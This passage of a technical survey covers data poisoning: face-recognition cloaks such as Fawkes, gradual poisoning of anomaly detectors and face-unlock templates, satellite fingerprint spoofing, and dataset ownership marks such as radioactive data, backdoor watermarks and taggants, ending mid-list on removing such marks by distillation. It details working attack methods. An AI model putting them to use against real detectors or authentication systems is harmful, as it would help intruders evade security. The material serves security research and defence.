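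In their survey, Wenger and colleagues assume that the tracker wants to recognise large numbers of people rather than one particular user. This is a fair limit on what a cloak should have to do, since someone determined to find one person can hire a private investigator. But it doesn't rebut Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, whose methods can undo thousands of people's cloaks at once with a new extractor or one round of fine-tuning.

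A cloaking tool could alter each user's photos in a secret, randomly chosen way, so that training on other people's cloaks wouldn't help the tracker. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mention this idea as an open problem. Such a tool would not stop a tracker who waits for a better extractor.

According to the ICLR commentary, reviewers were reluctant to accept the paper's conclusion as final. The commentary argues that cloaks give a false sense of security, but that a technical stopgap would still be useful because legislation is slow. This is a reasonable argument for developing better tools, but it is no reason to trust the existing ones.

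### Twenty old photographs and twenty new ones

Suppose Ana has had 20 ordinary photographs online under her name for years. She now installs Fawkes and posts 20 cloaked ones. A tracker scrapes all 40, and a street camera later takes her picture.

In a nearest-match search, the new picture might have a similarity of 0.7 to Ana's old photographs, 0.1 to the cloaked ones and 0.35 to the most similar stranger. The search would return the stranger if the tracker had only the cloaked pictures, but it returns Ana because the gallery also contains the old ones. The 20 cloaked pictures make no difference, and 2,000 wouldn't either, because the search needs only one good match. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues confirmed that even a single clean photograph greatly reduces the protection.

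If the tracker trains a classifier, half of Ana's training pictures are clean, far above the 15% at which Fawkes's protection rate had already fallen below 39%. To bring the clean share down to 15%, she would need

$$\frac{20}{0.15} - 20 \approx 113$$

cloaked photographs instead of 20, and the classifier would still recognise her more often than not.

Decoy photographs could help her more. At FoggySight's rates, she would need 40 to 80 from volunteers who know the recogniser, or $36 \times 20 = 720$ heavily altered ones against a service like Azure. She could more easily set up a second account of her own. Shan and colleagues report a protection rate above 80% with one such account when half of the user's photographs are clean, but in that test the user knew the classifier's feature extractor.

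The tracker can simply limit its search to photographs posted before the first cloaking tools came out in 2020, which excludes both the cloaked photographs and the decoys. The 20 old pictures would still be searchable. Deleting them from the web now helps against future scrapers, but not against a tracker that has already copied them.

Ana would be much better protected if she had no old photographs online. The tracker would then have to overcome the cloak itself, by fine-tuning or by waiting.

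### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent research has moved towards protecting the pictures a tracker compares with its gallery, rather than those in the gallery. Here, the tracker already has one photograph of Ana in its gallery and looks for others that she has posted under a false name. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DivTrackee versus DynTracker*, point out that earlier tests kept the gallery fixed. Their tracker adds each picture it recognises to the gallery and searches again. If it recognises one of Ana's protected pictures, it has an example of what they look like and can use it to find the rest.

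This made existing protections almost useless. Clip2Protect, which uses a generative model to add make-up to a face, protected fewer than 20% of the pictures. Fan and colleagues attribute the failure to protections that change every picture in a similar way. Their own method varies the changes and raised the protection rate by more than 40%. Updating a gallery like this is realistic: Wenger and colleagues report that US border authorities add photographs of foreign travellers to a larger reference database. (Such updating also lets an intruder gradually poison a stored biometric template.)

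The newest cloaks are easier to use. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) presents a system that takes one photograph of a user, generates varied synthetic pictures of the same face, and computes a single mask for all future photographs. Its designers compared it with 29 other methods on ten recognisers and found it effective. But using one mask for every picture may create the kind of regularity that Fan's tracker exploits. Fawkes computes a different cloak for each picture, partly to make cloaks harder to find and remove.

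Trackers can also try to clean the pictures. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) warns that purification with a diffusion model, which trainers also use against unlearnable examples, can remove the protection from a face photograph. The same process can also weaken protection that was itself created with a diffusion model, even as the tool is adding it.

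*AEGIS* (2025) tested other kinds of cleaning, though on three-dimensional face avatars rather than photographs. It put protected avatars through 49 transformations, including compression, noise removal and face-restoration software. With a version of the protection that made fainter changes, the recogniser matched an average of 4.8% of the avatars to the right person after these transformations, and 15.0% after the harshest cleaning. The result is encouraging, but the cleaning methods were general-purpose. The greater danger to Fawkes and LowKey was a tracker who trained on photographs those tools had altered.

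There is little recent evidence on Fawkes itself. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) tested it at its middle setting against an attacker who steals stored features and rebuilds the face from them. With Fawkes applied, the rebuilt faces fooled recognisers considerably less often, but they still often fooled MobileFace, a small model of the kind that runs on phones. So the cloak still disrupts some features, but the paper did not test whether a current tracker would recognise the user on the street.

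There is even less evidence on real users. People had downloaded Fawkes 500,000 times by April 2021, but we can't tell from this how many of them cloaked their pictures consistently, or whether cloaking stopped any tracker from recognising them. Users can't check whether it worked either, because they normally have no access to the tracker's recogniser.

*Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) tested people in the physical world, with promising results, but its method is evasion rather than poisoning. The user wears computer-designed patterns on the face when a camera is present. This reverses the order of moves, since the tracker has to choose a recogniser first and the user can change the pattern later. The method also works for people with old photographs online, if they are willing to wear the patterns in public.

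### When a cloak is still worth using, and what the law could do

A cloak is most useful to someone who has few or no clean photographs online but has to post some pictures, and who faces a tracker that uses an ordinary recogniser and makes no special effort. A new employee whose company requires a portrait for its website might be in this position. The cloak may work for a year or two, and takes under a minute of computing time per picture. It makes sense as an addition to posting less and removing name tags, but it isn't a reason to post more, and it is unsuitable for someone who would be in danger if a stalker or a government found them.

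Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need legislation restricting face recognition. Legislation has an advantage that follows from their argument, since it can apply to photographs that a tracker has already collected. A court or regulator can order a company to delete its gallery or stop selling searches, and then it doesn't matter whether the pictures were cloaked or how good the next extractor is. Canada has declared Clearview's business illegal. Shan and colleagues advise users to combine Fawkes with their legal rights to have online material removed.

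Laws vary between countries and work only where somebody enforces them. Some uses of face recognition that people object to may be legal. The ICLR commentary gives the example of Madison Square Garden in New York, which used face recognition to keep out lawyers whose firms were suing it. Evtimov and colleagues suggest a law requiring search companies to disclose their recognisers, which would directly help cloaking. Volunteers could then protect somebody with two to four decoys per clean photograph instead of 36, at least until the company changed its model.

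## Hiding an intruder from a detector that keeps learning

Many security systems learn what normal activity looks like and raise an alarm at anything too different. Normal activity changes, so operators retrain these detectors on recent data, some of which may come from an intruder. If a detector accepts slightly unusual activity and then learns from it, activity that is a little more unusual will pass next time. An intruder can repeat this until the detector accepts the planned attack.

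In tests, this kind of poisoning made a network monitor miss 28% of simulated attacks instead of 4%. After ten poisoned logins, it also let most simulated attackers log in as somebody else using their own undisguised face.

### How the boundary moves

Suppose a detector stores $n$ records, computes their average, and accepts anything within a distance $R$ of that average. The attacker submits a record just inside the boundary. The detector accepts and stores it, which moves the average by $R/(n+1)$ towards the new record. The boundary moves too, so the next record can lie a little further out.

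If the detector never discards a record, each new one has less influence than the last. To move the average a distance $d$, the attacker needs about

$$k \approx n\left(e^{d/R} - 1\right)$$

records. With 1,000 stored records and a planned intrusion at a distance of $4R$, the average has to move $3R$, which takes about 19,000 poison records. If each new record instead replaces an old one near the average, every poison record moves the average by $R/n$, and 3,000 are enough. Discarding old data helps a detector keep up with change, but also makes it easier to poison.

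Genuine records that arrive during the attack pull the average back. If a share $\nu$ of new records is poison and the rest stay around the original average, the average can move at most $\nu R/(1-\nu)$, as with an outlier filter that estimates its average from poisoned data. With 5% poison, this limit is $0.053R$, however long the attack lasts. Above 50%, the detector starts rejecting the genuine records, so they no longer limit how far the boundary can move. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives the best attack on this type of detector and the limits on its effect. The thesis *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates how many poison records an attacker would need against three other types.

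The limit above assumes a fixed $R$. Many detectors also learn how much variation is normal, so an attacker can widen the boundary as well as move it.

### Teaching a network monitor to expect a flood

A denial-of-service attack on a network floods a target with traffic. In 2004, Lakhina, Crovella and Diot designed a detector that looks for such floods in an internet provider's backbone. Every five minutes it records the traffic on each link as a list of numbers $x$. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so a few patterns account for most of the variation (four on Abilene, a US research network).

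The detector finds these patterns with principal component analysis (PCA). The first component is the direction in which the measurements vary most around their average $c$:

$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1} \sum_t \big(w^{\top}(x_t - c)\big)^2$$

Each further component does the same for the variation that remains. With the components as the columns of a matrix $V$, the detector subtracts whatever they explain from a new measurement and raises an alarm if the remainder is too large:

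$$\big\|(I - VV^{\top})(x - c)\big\|^2 > Q$$

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (*Antidote*, 2009) studied an attacker who plans to flood one route through the network. During the detector's training week, the attacker sends varying amounts of extra traffic, called chaff, along that route. PCA picks out patterns of large variation, so variation along the route becomes part of what the detector treats as normal. A flood of 100 units at right angles to all the normal patterns leaves a remainder of 100. If the chaff turns one component to within 20° of the flood's direction, the remainder falls to $100 \sin 20° \approx 34$, which may be too small to raise an alarm.

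*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010), a thesis by one of the researchers, gives the full results. The researchers simulated a flood on each of 144 routes in recorded Abilene traffic, for each of the 2,016 five-minute intervals in a week. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. An attacker who could see only the traffic entering at their own location, and who raised the average traffic on the affected links by 10%, increased this to 28%. An attacker who knew all the traffic in the network, including future traffic, increased it to 38%, but nobody could have that knowledge in practice. When the attacker with only local knowledge added 20%, the detector did little better than guessing. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reports that using more principal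 components doesn't help.

### Poisoning over several weeks

A sudden 10% rise in traffic might attract attention, so the researchers also tested a "boiling frog" attack, named after the folk tale that a frog won't notice water heating up slowly. The detector retrains every week on the previous week's traffic, after discarding any intervals that raised an alarm. The attacker starts with a little chaff and adds more each week. Each retrained detector tolerates more chaff than the last, so most of the new chaff gets into the training data.

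When traffic on the affected links grew by 5% a week, the detector missed half of the floods after three weeks. Reaching that miss rate in one week required an immediate rise of about 18%. With growth of 15% a week, the detector missed more than 70% after three weeks. With growth of 2% a week, it missed more than half after ten weeks. At the slower growth rates, the detector discarded only about 5% of the chaff.

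These weekly figures come from simulated traffic whose patterns stayed the same throughout. The real Abilene traffic changed so much that the detector often performed badly even without poisoning. Nelson argues that steady traffic is the easiest case for the detector, so the attack should also work in more realistic conditions. That is plausible, but an operator might not rely on a detector that already performs badly on ordinary traffic.

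### Measuring variation with medians

The researchers' defence, also called Antidote, changes how the detector measures variation. PCA uses squared distances, so a few extreme measurements can have a very large effect. Antidote uses the median absolute deviation:

$$\text{MAD} = \text{median}_i \, \big| r_i - \text{median}(r) \big|$$

For the readings 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12, the MAD is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.1. If an attacker changes the 12 to 1,000, the standard deviation rises to about 443 while the MAD stays at 1. An attacker has to control half of the readings to push the MAD as far as they like. Antidote looks for the directions with the largest MAD, using an existing search method by Croux and colleagues. It also replaces the average with a kind of median and uses medians to set the alarm threshold.

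Antidote performed almost as well as the original detector on clean traffic and missed about half as many floods on poisoned traffic. Against the slow attacks, which grew by 1% or 2% a week, it still missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks. The faster attacks peaked after a few weeks and then became less effective, because Antidote discarded more and more of the chaff.

The attack that used knowledge of the whole network was the least effective against Antidote, probably because the researchers designed it to defeat ordinary PCA. They did not design an attack specifically against Antidote, and Nelson leaves the worst case open. Other data filters looked effective until Koh and colleagues designed attacks to get past them, so Antidote's results may be optimistic.

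### Logging in with somebody else's face

A phone that unlocks by face recognition stores a template, a set of features computed from pictures of its owner. A face looks different with age, a beard or a change in lighting, so some systems add a new sample to the template after each successful login. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) showed how an attacker could exploit these updates.

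The attacker has one photograph of the owner and can hold the phone up to their own face, but can't edit the template directly. They wear coloured glasses designed to make the phone's feature extractor produce features between those of the two faces. At first, the phone accepts the disguise only if it closely resembles the owner. Each accepted login adds a sample to the template that is closer to the attacker's face, so the next disguise can be weaker. Eventually the phone accepts the attacker without glasses.

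Lovisotto and colleagues simulated this with photographs of 1,000 attacker-victim pairs, three feature extractors and three ways of comparing a new face with the template. Each template started with ten pictures of the owner. They counted an attack as successful once the system accepted more than half of the pictures showing the attacker without glasses. The ranges below cover the three extractors when all stored samples have equal weight.

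| How the system compares faces | Success after 1 injected sample | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the average sample | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Distance to the closest sample | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| One-class SVM, which learns a boundary around the samples | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

Comparing with the closest sample is the most vulnerable method because a single poison sample near the attacker's face is enough to fool it. When the system gave recent samples more weight, one injection succeeded against this method in 86–98% of cases. Cloaks likewise fail against a face search that needs only one good match.

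The owner could log in as usual because the system kept the old samples. In earlier attacks by Biggio and colleagues, new samples replaced old ones, and the system soon rejected the owner. An owner who can't log in is likely to register their face again, which removes the poison.

These attackers knew the feature extractor. When they used a different one as a surrogate model, success after ten injections fell to about 15%, mostly because they never found a disguise that the system would accept. The researchers also added the glasses to photographs digitally, so nobody wore them in front of a real phone, and real glasses give the attacker less control over the features.

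### Replacing a satellite's radio signature

A template may also describe a machine. Many older satellites can't prove cryptographically that a message is theirs, and replacing them is expensive. A ground station can instead recognise a transmitter by its fingerprint, the tiny distortions its hardware leaves in the signal (this is different from a model fingerprint). In *SATversary*, Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2025) attacked such a system using recorded signals from the Iridium satellites.

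The station stores one example message per transmitter and accepts a new message if its fingerprint lies within a distance $a$ of the example's. If the distance also exceeds a smaller threshold $u$, the new message replaces the example. The attacker therefore needs a chain of messages that ends near their own transmitter's fingerprint, with each message close enough to the last to be accepted but different enough to replace it.

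The researchers found such chains for most acceptance thresholds. Stricter thresholds required more steps, and the attack failed at the strictest ones. Even a successful attack left the station unable to recognise the real satellite, which its operator would probably notice.

Keeping both transmitters acceptable was much harder and failed when $a$ was below about 0.3. The final example has to lie within $a$ of both fingerprints, which is impossible if they are too far apart. An attacker could still keep both acceptable for as long as possible and then switch to replacing the satellite. A phone's face template doesn't have this protection, because it can store samples of both people.

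The attackers in this test knew the recognition model and the stored examples, and Smailes and colleagues assumed the attackers could insert messages. The researchers only simulated the poisoning on a computer, and they say it remains to be seen whether cheap radio hardware could transmit the messages accurately enough.

### Mislabelled records in a shared detector

When an intrusion detector is the shared model in federated learning, one dishonest participant can label its own attack traffic as harmless. *Cross Device Federated Intrusion Detector for Early Stage Botnet Propagation in IoT* (Famera, Shukla and Bhunia, 2023) simulated this with a detector that looks for signs that malware is recruiting household devices into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. The dishonest participant relabelled only the malicious packets from the network port most common in malicious traffic. On average,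 the detector classified only 71% of packets correctly. With so many ordinary errors, an operator could easily overlook that the detector was missing one kind of attack.

Detectors that don't use labels have a similar weakness. F-Secure's *poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* describes a detector that uses events from many computers to learn how often one program launches another. A dishonest participant could report a suspicious launch so often that it seems normal.

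### Comparing the defences

An operator can test each update on trusted data before accepting it. The spam defence Reject On Negative Impact does this, but Nelson reports that it reduced the share of legitimate mail classified correctly from 98% to 95%. It may also reject examples of a new kind of spam that the filter needs to learn. For detectors, Kloft and colleagues proposed undoing updates if the system starts rejecting too many trusted genuine samples. This wouldn't stop the attack on face templates, because that attack hardly changed how often the system rejected the owner. Lovisotto and colleagues also note that a phone normally has no separate set of trusted pictures.

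Testing whether the detector still catches known attacks may work better. A network operator could simulate floods after each retraining, as the Antidote paper did, and would see a rise in the miss rate like the paper's, from 4% to 28%. A phone can't run the same test, because the poison helps one particular stranger whose face it has no image of in advance. The poison hardly raised the chance of other strangers being accepted.

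Another defence limits how far the template or boundary can move. Biggio and colleagues proposed restoring the old template if several consecutive updates quickly move its average outside a set region. But Lovisotto and colleagues found that pictures of someone with a beard can form a separate cluster, so such a limit may also block genuine updates. Limiting only the size of each update slows a patient attacker but doesn't stop them, since traffic that grows 2% a week is 2.8 times as large after a year. Limiting the total change since the start would stop this, but would eventually block honest growth or ageing too.

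Lovisotto and colleagues' own defence checks the direction of change. If $c$ is the average of the owner's samples and $x_i$ and $x_{i+1}$ are two consecutive updates, the system computes

$$\cos\theta = \frac{(c - x_i)\cdot(c - x_{i+1})}{\|c - x_i\|\,\|c - x_{i+1}\|}$$

This value is high for poison samples because they all lie towards the attacker's face, while genuine updates usually point in more varied directions. The researchers set the threshold so that the test missed poison as often as it wrongly flagged genuine updates, which was 5% to 8% of the time. The test detected over 99% of attacks by the second injection, when the system still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's undisguised pictures. Error rates rose to 11% to 15% for owners who wore glasses or sunglasses, which also change a face's features in a consistent direction.

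The direction check may work less well in everyday use. In the experiments, the poison samples arrived one after another, but a phone's owner would often log in between them, so the system would have to compare updates that aren't consecutive. The check also can't detect the first injection, because there is no earlier one to compare it with, and one injection is sometimes all the attacker needs. For network traffic, the check could mistake a route that is becoming more popular for a poisoned one.

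A system can also stop an attacker from deciding when it learns. Windows Hello, Microsoft's login system, asks for a PIN or password before it updates a face template, so an attacker who has only fooled the camera can't change the template. This is less convenient for the owner. For satellites, Smailes and colleagues suggest that the ground station's operator could choose when to update the stored example, or pick a new one at random from recent messages. An attacker would then have to keep sending convincing messages for much longer.

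## Marking a dataset so that models trained on it can be identified

A dataset's owner may poison their own data so that any model trained on it carries a trace they can find later. Typically, the owner has published the dataset for research only and suspects that a company trained a commercial model on it. The company keeps its training data secret, so the owner has to examine the model, often just by sending it inputs and reading its outputs.

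*Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) points out that training ignores details that don't help the model choose a label, so an ordinary image watermark doesn't help identify models trained on a dataset. The owner needs a mark that does help the model choose a label. The mark should also do little harm, since many people use the dataset with permission, and the test for it needs a known rate of false accusations. Some marks work with as little as 0.1% to 1% of the images altered, but a thief who expects a mark can remove most kinds and lose only a few points of accuracy.

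### What a p-value does and doesn't prove

The owner marks the data with a secret, such as a pattern or a direction, and later measures how strongly a suspect model responds to it. The p-value is the probability that a model which never saw the marked data would respond at least as strongly. An owner who accuses only when p is below 0.01 has at most a 1% chance of falsely accusing such a model.

To calculate p, the owner has to know how innocent models respond, but they can't test every innocent model. Choosing the secret at random solves this problem. In the photo-sharing example, an innocent recogniser may react strongly to some of the 1,000 patterns, but the operator's random draw doesn't depend on which ones, so the false accusation rate is the same for every innocent recogniser. This holds only if the operator keeps the first draw, because someone who tries new secrets until one fits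 can accuse anybody.

A p-value of 0.01 means that a model that wasn't trained on the data would give a result at least this strong 1% of the time. *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes it roughly as a 99% chance that the accused is guilty, but that chance also depends on how many of the tested models used the data. Suppose an owner tests 1,000 models, ten of which used the data, and catches all ten. With a threshold of 0.01, they also accuse about ten of the 990 innocent developers, so about half of the accusations are false. With a threshold of 0.00001, they would have only about a 1% chance of accusing anyone innocent. An owner who tests many models therefore needs very small p-values.

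### Radioactive data

Sablayrolles and colleagues named their method after the radioactive tracers that doctors use. A classifier turns an image $x$ into a list of $d$ features, $\phi(x)$, and gives class $i$ the score $w_i^{\top}\phi(x)$, where $w_i$ is that class's list of weights. For each class $i$, the owner picks a random direction $u_i$ of length 1 as the mark and shifts the features of the marked images from $\phi(x)$ to $\phi(x) + \beta u_i$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the mark.

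Training then turns $w_i$ towards $u_i$. With the usual loss $-\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the right class, one step of size $\alpha$ on a marked image changes the weights by

$$\Delta w_i = \alpha (1 - p_i)\big(\phi(x) + \beta u_i\big)$$

$\alpha$ and $1 - p_i$ are never negative, so each marked image adds a small multiple of $u_i$ to $w_i$. To test a model, the owner computes the cosine similarity between $u_i$ and $w_i$.

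If a model was not trained on the marked data, $u_i$ is a random direction independent of $w_i$. If we rotate the axes so that $w_i$ lies along the first one, the cosine is the first coordinate of $u_i$. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and have the same distribution, so each averages $1/d$. The cosine has a mean of 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$. With 512 features, this is about 0.044. A cosine of 0.15 is then 3.4 standard deviations above zero, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.0003.

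The owner drew each class's direction separately, so they can combine the results with a standard formula known as Fisher's method:

$$Z = -2 \sum_{i=1}^{C} \ln p^{(i)}$$

Here $p^{(i)}$ is the p-value for class $i$ and $C$ is the number of classes. If the model was not trained on the marked data, $Z$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2C$ degrees of freedom. A p-value of 0.1 is weak evidence for any one class, but ten such classes together give $Z \approx 46$ and a combined p-value of about 0.0008. Over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, very slight alignments can add up to strong evidence.

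In practice the owner can only change pixels. They take a trained feature extractor and look for an altered image $\tilde{x}$ that minimises

$$-\big(\phi(\tilde{x}) - \phi(x)\big)^{\top} u_i + \lambda_1 \|\tilde{x} - x\| + \lambda_2 \|\phi(\tilde{x}) - \phi(x)\|$$

The first term rewards movement along $u_i$, and the other two keep the changes to the pixels and features small. A hard limit on each pixel's change keeps the mark invisible.

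A company that trains from scratch will have a different feature extractor, whose features aren't aligned with the owner's. The owner therefore runs unmarked images through both extractors, fits a linear map between the two sets of features, and uses it to translate the suspect model's weights. The map doesn't depend on the secret directions, so the p-value is still valid.

Sablayrolles and colleagues marked 1% of ImageNet, or about 13 images per class. When they retrained only the final layer of a ResNet-18, the p-value was $10^{-38}$. When they trained the whole network from scratch, it was about $10^{-4}$, and accuracy changed by no more than the normal variation between runs. The mark also carried over to other architectures, with p-values from about $10^{-7}$ for ResNet-50 to 0.007 for VGG-16. Two networks trained only on unmarked data gave p-values of 0.15 and 0.51, neither of which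 is significant.

Random cropping during training helped the network learn the mark. Without it, the p-value with 1% of the images marked was 0.22, so the test would not have detected that the network was trained on marked data. The mark was also weaker when the owner's extractor had been trained on a different kind of data. For photographs of places, marked with an extractor trained on ImageNet, the researchers needed to mark 10% of the images to get a p-value of 0.0005.

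All these tests require the model's weights, which the owner might get from a public release or through a court. An owner with just query access can compare the model's loss on marked and unmarked images, but in experiments this worked only when at least 20% of the training set was marked. If the model returns full probabilities, the owner can instead train a copy to imitate its answers (distillation) and test the copy's weights. This gave a p-value of 0.0009 with 2% of the training set marked and 0.03 with 1%, but it requires a very large number of queries.

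### Backdoors as proof of ownership

A backdoor is much easier to test through queries. *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking* (2020) proposed using backdoors to mark public datasets, and Li, Zhu and colleagues developed the idea in *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (2022). The owner adds a trigger, such as a small square in one corner, to 10% of the images and gives them all the same target label. To check a suspect model, the owner takes 100 test images from other classes and compares the probability of the target label with and without the trigger. The owner uses a paired t-test to check whether the trigger raises this probability by more than a chosen margin, here 0.2.

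On CIFAR-10, the mark lowered accuracy by at most one point, and the trigger produced the target label at least 94% of the time. The p-values ranged from $10^{-56}$ to $10^{-163}$. If the model gave only labels, the test still worked but gave weaker evidence, with p-values as high as 0.018 on a subset of ImageNet.

The t-test treats the 100 images as the random sample, so a p-value of $10^{-163}$ shows that this particular model responds to the trigger very consistently, but it doesn't show that innocent models rarely respond to it. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Data Taggants*, point out that nobody has proved that an honest model would stay within the chosen margin. A trigger that looks like a cat's ear could raise the probability of "cat" in any good classifier.

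In Li and colleagues' tests, models that had not been trained on the marked data were correctly cleared, with p-values near 1. But a model can respond to a trigger without having been trained on it. When Sablayrolles and colleagues used a noise pattern as a backdoor trigger, any similar noise also activated the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues tested a trigger that the owner had optimised to survive distillation, and the strongest version made a model that had never seen marked data give the target label 93% of the time. To guard against this, an owner could draw the trigger at random from a long list and report how the model responds to all the others.

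### Marks that plant less of a vulnerability

Backdoor marks are also open to an ethical objection, because anyone who discovers the trigger can make every model trained on the dataset output the target label, including the models of honest users. If the dataset contains traffic signs, for example, marking it to protect the owner's copyright puts road users at risk.

Some of the same researchers raised this objection in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2022), which gives the marked images random labels so that the trigger scatters the model's answers over many classes. The owner then tests whether the trigger lowers the probability of the right label. On CIFAR-10, the trigger caused errors in 92% of test images, and the test's p-value was $10^{-36}$. A version with clean labels is harder to spot but lowered accuracy on images without the trigger from 92.5% to 87.0%.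 The method reduces the vulnerability, because an attacker who finds the trigger can no longer choose which wrong answer the model gives, but the attacker can still cause errors.

*Domain Watermark* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) marks a dataset so that models trained on it correctly classify certain images that other models get wrong. The owner trains a small network to redraw images in a style that ordinary classifiers usually misclassify, while keeping the true label the same. The owner then makes faint changes to 10% of the training images so that a model trained on them learns to classify images in that style. Models trained on the marked CIFAR-10 classified 90% of the redrawn images correctly, compared with 13% for models trained without the marked data. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the figures were 58% and 6%.

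This method plants no wrong answer, so it meets the objection much better. But the test works only if a model that wasn't trained on the dataset fails on the strange style. Such a model might handle that style anyway if it was trained on far more varied pictures, and the owner would then wrongly accuse its developer.

Backdoor marks remain in use despite the objection to them. *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) still lists wrong classifications as an inherent drawback of these marks, but *X-Mark* (2026) uses a clean-label backdoor to protect medical images, even though a planted error could do more harm in medicine than in most other fields.

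### Isotopes for one person's photographs

All these owners control a whole dataset, but someone who only posts selfies controls neither the labels nor other people's pictures. *Data Isotopes for Data Provenance in DNNs* (Wenger, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for this situation. The user blends a faint, unusual picture, called the mark, into some of their own photographs. A trainer who scrapes the photographs will probably give them all the same label, such as the user's name, and the model learns a weak link between the mark and that label.

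To test for the link, the user collects a small set of similar photographs of other people, adds the mark, and checks whether the probability of the label rises. The rise is usually too small to change the model's answer, so the mark does less harm than a backdoor. A statistical test over many pairs of pictures can still detect the rise. The user doesn't have to train a model or understand gradients, but has to accept some visible distortion.

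The test was 97% accurate on ImageNet and 89% accurate on Google's Vertex AI, a commercial training service. It also distinguished up to 215 marks in a single face recogniser. Physical objects worked as marks with up to 95% accuracy, so a person could wear one in front of a camera. Isotopes don't prevent recognition of the user, which is the purpose of a cloak, but evidence from the test could support a legal demand to delete the data.

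### Random keys and random labels

Bouaziz and colleagues wanted a test that works by querying the model and has a false accusation rate that can be calculated. They named their marks taggants, after the substances that manufacturers add to materials to trace them. The dataset's owner makes several secret keys, each a random-noise image paired with a random label. The owner alters a few ordinary training images so that a model trained on them will connect each noise image with its label. These alterations are computed with Geiping's gradient alignment, using each key in place of the target image and its wrong label. The owner does not have to publish the noise images, and all the training images keep their correct labels.

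To test a model, the owner shows it the $K$ noise images and counts how often the secret label is among its top $k$ answers. An innocent model may have strong opinions about noise, but the owner drew the labels at random. With $C$ classes, each key therefore succeeds by luck with probability $k/C$, and the p-value for $m$ successes is

$$p = \sum_{z=m}^{K} \binom{K}{z} \left(\frac{k}{C}\right)^{z} \left(1 - \frac{k}{C}\right)^{K-z}$$

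With ten keys, 1,000 classes and the top ten answers counted, each key has a 1% probability of succeeding by chance. The p-value is 0.10 for one success, about 0.0001 for three, and about $10^{-17}$ for nine.

The researchers altered 0.1% of ImageNet and trained vision transformers on it. On average, 87.5% of the keys succeeded, with no measurable loss of accuracy. The researchers had made 20 keys and kept the ten that were easiest to plant, so the labels weren't entirely random, but even nine successes out of 20 would have a p-value below $10^{-12}$. Three methods for detecting poison flagged the altered images about as often as unaltered ones.

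The mark was much weaker when the thief's training differed from the owner's. When the thief cropped and recoloured images differently, 32.5% of the keys succeeded. This fell to about 10% when the thief also trained a transformer on marks made with a ResNet-18. The paper's p-values combine four separately trained models, and an owner who tests a single model and sees one key in ten succeed has almost no evidence that it was trained on the marked data.

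| Mark | What the owner needs to control | Access to the suspect model | What a low p-value makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive data | About 1% of the training images | Weights, or enough queries to train a copy | That the weights line up with random directions by luck |
| Backdoor | Images and usually labels; 10% in the tests | Probabilities, or labels for a weaker test | That this model's response to the trigger is a fluke of the test images |
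| Untargeted backdoor | Images, and labels in the stronger version | Probabilities | The same |
| Domain watermark | Images; 10% in the main tests | Probabilities | That this model does much worse on the strange style |
| Isotope | One person's photographs | Probabilities, plus similar photographs | That the mark has no effect on the label's probability |
| Taggants | About 0.1% of the images, and a good surrogate model | Top ten labels | That the model agrees with random labels by luck |

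Only radioactive data and taggants have a false accusation rate that follows from the owner's random choices. For the other marks, the owner has to show by experiment that models not trained on the dataset don't respond to the mark, and testing a wider variety of such models gives better evidence.

### Fingerprints that reappear in generated pictures

An image generator can be identified from the pictures it produces, even though it has no labels to test. *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models* (2020) describes a method in which one neural network hides a string of bits in every training image and a second network learns to read it. A generator trained on these images reproduces the string in all the pictures it makes. Data hidden in the training images by conventional methods did not carry over to the generated pictures.

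The false accusation rate again follows from a random choice. If the developer chooses each bit by a coin flip, the string read from an unrelated picture will match about half of the bits. With 100 bits, the chance that an unrelated picture matches 75 or more is about three in ten million.

The main use is tracing deepfakes. A developer who gives each released generator its own string can tell from a fake picture which generator made it. Here the same person marks the data and trains the model, so tracing depends on developers' cooperation and doesn't work for generators trained on unmarked pictures.

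A forger might also copy a developer's mark into their own picture to put the blame on the developer. *Reject and Report* (2026) addresses this problem for watermarks that generators add when they make a picture. Its detector can report a forgery as well as reject it. When forgers changed their pictures to avoid the report, the detector accepted at most 1.8% of these pictures as genuine. An additional check blocked every forgery made by small changes to the pixels, but wrongly flagged 0.4% of genuine, undistorted pictures. The detector has not been tested against forgers who train their own version of its secret component.

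### Removing a mark

A thief can try to clean the data before training, and *Mendata* (2023) presents its method for purifying training data as an attack on radioactive data. Sablayrolles and colleagues had warned that analyzing the features would probably reveal their marks. A thief can also fine-tune or prune the trained model, but neither works well. The untargeted backdoor still caused errors more than half of the time after either one.

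Zhu and colleagues argue that such tests gave owners a false sense of security. They designed a stronger attack based on distillation:

1. Train a "teacher" model on the stolen dataset in the normal way, marks included.
2. Take a large public collection of other pictures. Use a separate model that connects images with text to sort them into the dataset's classes, and keep typical pictures on which the teacher agrees.
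3. Train a "student" on these pictures only, using the teacher's probabilities as the answers. Distort some of the pictures in ways that confuse the teacher most, and train the student to ignore the distortions.

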